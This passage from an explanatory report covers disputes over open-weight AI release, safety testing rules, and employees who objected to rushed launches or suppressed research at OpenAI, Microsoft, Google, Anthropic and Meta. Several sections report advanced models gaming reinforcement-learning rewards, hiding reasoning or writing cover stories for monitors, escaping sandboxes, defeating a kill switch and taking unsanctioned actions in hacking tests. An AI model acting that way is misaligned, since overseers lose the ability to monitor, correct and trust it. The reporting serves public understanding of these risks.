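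OpenAI's position is hard to interpret. It was not among the first signatories but joined over the weekend, as Google did. Yet The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was seeking something narrower than a ban.

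Anthropic was also accused of inconsistency. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* says that in June the company called the export order disproportionate because other models could do the same things. Supporters of open weights use similar reasoning when they argue that restrictions take a capability away only from people who obey the rules. But Anthropic had asked to keep selling a model it could still monitor and withdraw, which The Next Web accepts is different from giving the weights away.

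An argument can be correct even if a company profits from it. No one can recall published weights, whether or not Anthropic gains by saying so, and closed models did fail on Hugging Face's log, even though the company's business depends on open ones. A financial interest is a good reason to scrutinize claims that outsiders can't verify and to examine whom a proposed rule would burden.

Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by proposing to exempt smaller developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's framework would apply only to developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone.

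### Tiered and delayed release

Many proposals fall between fully open and fully closed release. Özcan and colleagues suggest a tiered system, in which developers may release a model more openly if they can show that doing so is safe. Most models could remain open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer would give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank checks scientists who want to use its medical data. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment where they could not copy the weights.

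Controlled environments are safer than selective downloads because downloaded weights can leak, as LLaMA's did. But they cost money to run, and some research requires more freedom than they allow. A tiered system also needs thresholds that every developer accepts. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests.

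A developer can also open access to a model first and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, and OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in 2025, citing safety. A delay is useful if defenders can use the time. A few months may be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a model can find, but not to prepare for a new pathogen.

Vetted access can continue indefinitely, and it would meet some of the needs that now lead professionals to use open weights. Mishcon de Reya notes that closed models often refuse to help with security testing even when the tester has a contract and written permission. The firm proposes different levels of access, with accountability for those who receive more. Developers would still decide whom to trust, unless a law or an independent body set the criteria.

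### The same tests for open and closed models

Mandatory testing would apply to a model before anyone decided how to release it. Amodei argued for testing whether open models are riskier rather than assuming the answer. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory testing based on what a model can do.

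The same rule could still affect open-weight and closed models very differently. A closed model with dangerous abilities might pass because its developer monitors users and blocks harmful requests. An open-weight model with the same abilities might fail because a realistic test has to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards. The rule could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. Its supporters can reply that the difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but the rule would still not be neutral in practice.

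By contrast, Trump administration officials told AI companies in August that open-weight models would be exempt from the administration's voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a system of regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation either.

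Members of Congress have since proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under discussion in early December that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Anthropic's own draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. According to Baker Botts, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model might soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage.

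An American law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since they would endanger China too. Just Security proposes a fallback that doesn't depend on Chinese consent. The United States would test Chinese models itself, publish the results, and use them to decide which models American cloud companies may host. This would make a dangerous model harder to rent but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

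## When have researchers objected that a model was being released too soon?

The dispute over open weights is about releases that nobody can reverse, but employees who objected to an early release have mostly worried about closed models, which their employers could still restrict or withdraw. Until 2026, they usually complained about faults in one product or hurried safety checks before one launch. In autumn 2026, the most prominent objectors were more worried that companies were building such powerful models at all.

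### Copilot Designer

In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He did not work on the product, which ran on OpenAI's model DALL-E 3 and was already public. In December he told Microsoft that he had found a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to take the model offline. Jones says that he deleted the letter after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

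In January 2024 Jones sent his complaint to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State, and in March to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. By then he objected mainly to what the tool drew in response to ordinary requests. CNBC reported that the words "car accident" alone could produce images of sexualised women beside wrecked cars, while Google's app store listed the app as suitable for everyone. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he wanted the company to warn users and change the age rating.

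Both companies said in January that the technique Jones reported in December did not bypass their safety filters. That denial does not cover the violent and sexualised images he complained about in March, which the tool made without any special technique. Those outputs are well documented, since CNBC's reporters produced similar images themselves. The story about the lawyers comes from Jones's own account.

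Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for raising them. Within days of the article, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts, but CNBC found that the prompt "car accident" still produced violent images. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, records that Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market.

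### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major uses of OpenAI's models before either company went ahead. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until the following March.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, made the test public in June 2024, two months after he left. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, that the board found out about it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. He had heard about the missing approval from others.

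Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later corrected his statement, telling the newspaper that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft has therefore conceded Kokotajlo's main claim, but his statement that the board did nothing afterwards is still an allegation.

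An OpenAI employee had raised the matter much earlier, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*. After a six-hour board meeting, the employee stopped one of OpenAI's independent directors in a hallway and asked about the missed approval, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* partly supports this account. It summarizes an article in The Atlantic based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, and reports that before the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, directors had discovered he "had not been forthcoming" about several issues, including a breach of the safety board's procedures. Hagey's account suggests that this breach was the Indian test.

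Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023. The chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. A small trial is a sensible way to find such problems before a full launch, but Microsoft had set up the safety board with OpenAI so that Microsoft would not decide alone when a trial was safe. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught the chatbot's behaviour.

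### Hurried testing at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the catastrophic-risk tests that OpenAI had recently introduced in its Preparedness Framework. Its three anonymous sources said that staff had complained internally but still had to fit the tests into a single week. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

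OpenAI denied that it had cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests on a compressed schedule, and that this was not the best way to work. So both sides agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether the tests suffered.

In September the *Wall Street Journal* published a more serious allegation. Its anonymous sources said that staff had relied on incomplete data before the launch, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline medium. Its framework at that time allowed the release of medium-risk models, so by the published rating OpenAI broke no rule. However, OpenAI didn't publish the system card until August, so for three months after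 the launch nobody outside the company could check the decision against the test results.

The *Financial Times* reported similar complaints in April 2025, days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. Eight people familiar with the company's testing said staff and outside groups now had days to test models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. Former employees also complained that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released.

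OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. AIWI includes these complaints in its collection, but its summary leaves out OpenAI's replies. The group worked from public sources and did not contact the companies.

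Testing can be faster without being worse, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and people who have already tested GPT-4 know better what to look for in its successors. But automated tests mostly find problems that someone has already thought of. If GPT-4's testers really needed two months to notice some of its abilities, a team with a week would probably miss similar surprises.

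METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had early access to o3 and said on the record that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time, using only simple tools. It thought more effort would probably have brought out stronger performance. METR's account supports the sources' claim that testers were short of time, but it does not show that o3 was unsafe. OpenAI released the model on 16 April, five days after the newspaper's article appeared.

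### The "adult mode" dismissal

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, known as "adult mode", in the first quarter of 2026. To do this, it needed to relax safeguards it had trained into its existing models, but it did not need to release a new one.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan for ChatGPT's adult mode inside the company. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, she told colleagues that it could harm users, that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers out, and that the company's protections against child-exploitation material were not good enough. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's account of the newspaper's report in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

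OpenAI says it fired Beiermeister for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex, and denies that her departure was related to the concerns she raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

The public record does not show who is right. According to the newspaper's sources, she objected before her dismissal, but an executive in her position objects to many plans, and the order of events can't show why the company dismissed her. OpenAI has not published evidence for its accusation. Employers often have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, including the privacy of the person who complained, but the same secrecy would protect a company that had used the complaint as an excuse.

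Others shared her concerns. In March OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff and investors. Staff worried that users would form unhealthy attachments and that minors would see sexual content, while investors saw a lot of risk for little profit. OpenAI had also found it hard to train models on sexual content after years of training them to avoid it. The company said it wanted to study the effects of sexual conversations first.

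OpenAI also had a business reason to drop the feature. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that the company was concentrating on products for businesses and had closed its video app Sora less than a week earlier. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company's change of mind suggests that Beiermeister's objections were reasonable, but it doesn't show why she lost her job.

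### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, though not to stop a particular launch. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a long post on X, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had persuaded themselves that they had to win the race, because no competitor would be as careful. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. He expected competition to eventually push even a careful company to accept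 greater risks.

More time for testing would have answered many of the complaints about GPT-4o and o3, but not Coxon's objection. He thought that a company could test each model properly and still be acting irresponsibly by building ever stronger ones.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied when the Associated Press asked for comment (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). But two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that concern increased with seniority and that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

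These statements are good evidence of what some senior staff believe. Sceptics have often suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Hubinger's and Marks's posts fit that claim, though they can't show what other executives say in private.

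The statements are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Nobody can measure the probability of human extinction from AI, and Hubinger was giving a personal judgement. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. So the Anthropic researchers are not unusual in taking the possibility seriously. Researchers could still all be wrong in the same direction, because they have little experience with systems like this.

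Anthropic's best answer to Coxon is the theory he attacked, that if the most careful company stopped, the others would continue and it would lose its influence over the technology and any rules for it. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the related argument that researchers would need stronger AI to help make later AI safe. But he also said it was risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and he supported voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

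Coxon did not name a product that either company could withdraw in response. On 28 August, OpenAI had already started training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to "put your head down" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

### David Robinson and "iterative deployment"

David Robinson objected to the way OpenAI released models in general. During his three and a half years there, he helped write the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. In early October 2026, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his charge that OpenAI "sprints from one launch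 to the next" without enough care.

Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which relies on improving safeguards as each release exposes problems. OpenAI had defended this policy in a 2025 statement, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company wrote that it used to expect very advanced AI to arrive in one sudden step, but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. It argued that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It cited its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of the older thinking, which it said had led to caution out of proportion to what the model could do.

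This argument is strong when each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over and its failures are small enough for people to repair. Chatbots mostly met both conditions. If one gave bad medical advice, OpenAI could find the pattern and retrain the model.

Robinson agreed that the policy had worked for chatbots. He thought it no longer did because models had become agents, which carry out tasks on their own and can do damage before anyone steps in. He explained the problem in an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Developers keep an untested agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment it is not supposed to be able to leave, but they also train it in skills, such as hacking, that help it get out. If it becomes better at escaping than people are at containing it, safety depends on whether it behaves well when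 nobody is watching.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, the essay cited as evidence the Hugging Face break-in and a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Robinson contrasted this with commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake.

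Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when people aren't looking, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. Companies could make the first change and keep releasing models, but the second would stop them from building much stronger ones until researchers had solved a problem that has no known solution.

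In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its report on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting the history of that release. He argued that the staged release of GPT-2 had been iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) also reports his concern that OpenAI's statement favoured releasing a model unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. If it did, the burden of proof would fall on employees who object to a release, often with only days to collect evidence.

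OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training. Its claim about holding models back has some support, because shortly before the essay appeared it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. In November it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

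OpenAI could also argue that the Hugging Face break-in supports iterative deployment, because the damage was limited and the company tightened its rules afterwards. Robinson worries that the damage from a later failure might not be limited. Past incidents can't settle this disagreement, because it is about systems that don't exist yet. He has better evidence for the narrower claim that OpenAI's containment failed more than once in 2026, and he had worked closely enough with its safety reports to judge how the company responded.

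Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of culture, but he left because he believed this was nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. His departure added to an upheaval among OpenAI's safety staff that also included Heidecke's exit and the dismissal of three researchers accused of mishandling sensitive information.

### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

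On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

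The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach the model to cheat, because a model that passes by cheating also gets the reward. More capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around their safeguards.

The second problem concerns how developers check on a model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it to catch dangerous plans. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. The two problems make each other worse. Developers need to see how a model reached its result to know whether it cheated, and this is becoming harder to see as models get better at cheating.

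Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use, perhaps offering outsiders only products built on them for fields such as science and mathematics. This would keep a dangerous model away from malicious customers but do little about a model that its own developer can't control, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

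An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Axios, saying that a model is not safe merely because outsiders can't use it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models despite the cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies that Axios published, neither company denied the sources' description of the models.

Several employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios included no response from executives to this accusation. The accusation is also harder to verify than the technical claims. Test records could show that a model hid its reasoning, but the employees' fear is a prediction, even if they know the executives well.

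Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models six days after the article was published. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had released the week before the article.

### What anonymous sources can establish

The people who described the hurried testing to newspapers and the employees who spoke to Axios all spoke anonymously. Readers can't check who they are, but the journalists usually can, and they can also ask for documents or compare the sources' accounts. A report based on more than two dozen people is therefore good evidence of serious concern inside the companies.

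Axios' reporting is weaker evidence of how common that concern is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Some of Axios' sources also worked outside the companies. "Many employees" could mean a majority of the safety researchers or a small minority of the staff.

The number of sources also doesn't show how many people saw the evidence themselves. If one researcher watches a model hide its reasoning in a test and describes it at a meeting, ten colleagues could later mention it to a reporter, who would then have ten sources who never saw the test. Kokotajlo's claim about India was second-hand in this way. Its central part turned out to be true, but outsiders learned that only because Microsoft corrected its denial.

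Public documents can confirm some of what anonymous sources say. Anthropic's August risk report, which disclosed Model 2, confirms that the company had a stronger model than its public ones, but not that the difference was as large as the sources claimed in November. Axios noted at the time of the report that Model 2 was a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. The sources may have had newer models in mind.

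There is also independent evidence that current models are hard to control. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 actions. This evidence makes the sources' claims about stronger models more believable, though it can't confirm what happened in the companies' internal tests.

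Similar warnings date back to at least March 2024, when *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. The 2026 warnings depended less on the word of unnamed people, because they followed incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed. That makes it harder to argue that insiders sound alarmed whatever the state of the technology.

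After the November article, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". In a public hearing, members of Congress could ask each witness what they had seen firsthand and which model they meant, but the witnesses would have to give up the anonymity that had made it safer to speak.

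## When have researchers objected that work was being withheld?

Researchers at AI companies have also complained that their employers were withholding something the public or other scientists need. Most wanted to publish findings about the technology's harms, or to let outside specialists see enough of a company's work to judge whether it was safe. They have rarely asked for the release of a model's weights.

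### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. It mainly surveyed existing research, covering the energy that training consumes and the racist and sexist text in datasets too large for anyone to check. The paper also argued that language models drew effort away from other kinds of AI research, and that fluent machine-written text could easily fool people. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine used its language model BERT, as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) pointed out.

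The paper passed Google's internal review, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract it or remove her own name and those of several team members. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru had a week to comply. Her manager read her a list of objections but had been told not to give her a copy. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the objections were that the paper painted too bleak a picture and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. She sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper.

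Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had allowed one day for a review that required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for comments. He also wrote that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

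Other researchers doubted that Google normally applied these standards. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked at Google, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Colleagues who supported Gebru published figures suggesting that nearly half of Google's papers reached reviewers with a day's notice or less. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said that the conference would review the paper anyway.

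Dean may have been right that the authors left out relevant work, although the draft had 128 references and discussed some of the research he mentioned. Authors can fix such gaps in a revision, but Google had ordered a retraction. Nothing in Dean's email suggests that the paper would have revealed a secret or helped anyone do harm.

On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once her team could manage without her. The same day she emailed an internal list for women in Google's AI research, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and telling colleagues that writing more documents about diversity was pointless. Kacholia rejected these terms the next day and wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. She added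 that parts of Gebru's email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google maintains that Gebru resigned. According to Information Age, Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had only set out conditions, which she planned to discuss after her holiday. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru offered to leave at a later date, but only if Google refused her terms. Google ended her employment sooner, citing her conduct. "Fired" is therefore the more natural word, even though her ultimatum gave Google the opportunity.

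Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a protest letter. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some scientists were refusing to review Google's AI papers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into Gebru's departure. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents. Simonite's sources said she had used a script to collect notes from her work email about alleged discrimination.

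The paper came out at an ACM conference in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* gives the published author list, which includes Gebru and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. Google had failed to suppress the findings and had made the paper famous, though many researchers thought it was an unremarkable survey.

Reuters had already reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in another paper. That instruction is stronger evidence that Google was protecting its reputation than the dispute over Gebru's references, because it concerned tone rather than accuracy.

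### Limits on publishing at OpenAI

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had made the Indian test of GPT-4 public that June, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI researchers faced a "chilling effect" if they tried to publish work on the risks of highly advanced AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish.

Miles Brundage made a milder complaint when he left OpenAI that October. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the subjects he thought important. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules. He accepted that a company could reasonably limit what its researchers publish, but the limits had become too much for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

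Neither man identified a paper that OpenAI had blocked, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were removing trade secrets or criticism. Kokotajlo's claim about lobbyists is more serious because a lobbyist mainly judges how a paper will affect the company's interests, while a security specialist may have good reason to read a paper on AI risk before the public does. Brundage is easier to trust when he says the limits had tightened, because he defended the principle behind them and left on good terms. Both men went on to publish freely about AI risk from outside the company.

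In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. OpenAI researchers had co-written a widely cited 2023 paper estimating how many American jobs language models could affect. According to Wired, at least two members of the economic research team had since left, partly because of the company's reluctance. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

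OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to these concerns in an internal message. He argued that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the results. OpenAI told Wired that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work.

Kwon's argument is a good reason to do more than publish, but it doesn't justify delaying a finding about job losses until the company has a remedy, since governments and workers might need the warning to prepare their own. OpenAI did still publish some work that could alarm workers. The month Cunningham left, it released GDPval, a test in which experts compared AI models' output with that of professionals in dozens of occupations. Wired's sources knew the team, but there is still no public list of the studies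 that OpenAI held back or decided not to begin.

### Yann LeCun and Meta

Researchers have also disagreed with employers that stopped publishing model weights. The best-known example is Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, and argued for years that leading models should be open. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, four months after Mark Zuckerberg backed away from open release.

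LeCun said he was leaving Meta to found a company that would develop "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long thought that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was investing heavily in them. It would therefore be misleading to say that he resigned because Meta was withholding models. Meta also did not launch the closed model Muse Spark until April 2026, months after he left.

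Restrictions on publishing may still have contributed to LeCun's decision. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another review before FAIR's researchers could publish papers, and that LeCun had talked about stepping down partly because of it. If that report is right, he objected to limits on sharing research findings as well as to closed models.

A scientist of LeCun's reputation can raise money and release models elsewhere. Someone who wants a particular employer's weights published has fewer options, because taking the weights would be theft and the employer has usually done nothing wrong by keeping them. This may help explain why few researchers who favour open weights have publicly resigned.

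### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on its safety team. The dispute concerned the designs of OpenAI's models and its records of how its AI agents had behaved. OpenAI limited outsiders' access to both.

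By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Such a model might be more capable, but it would be harder to supervise. The designs had become a safety issue because monitors depend on a model's written reasoning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper that urged developers to keep that reasoning readable, and Wang was a co-author.

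A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then, with OpenAI's authorisation, gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

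Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wanted to keep METR from seeing its intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

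On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". But OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor, according to questions that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published on 9 September.

To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

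All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They also say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak said the company told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

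Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for the dismissal unclear.

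On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a four-page letter addressed to board members and three oversight bodies (the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council), according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the norms of the time, and that the company had improvised its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation. They feared that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak up.

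thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the letter's three recommendations: OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with outside specialists. The letter's writers did not ask to be reinstated, but they did ask for clear rules about such contacts so that employees would not have to guess what was allowed.

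OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally kept personnel matters private. They endorsed the recommendations on monitoring and outside auditors. OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

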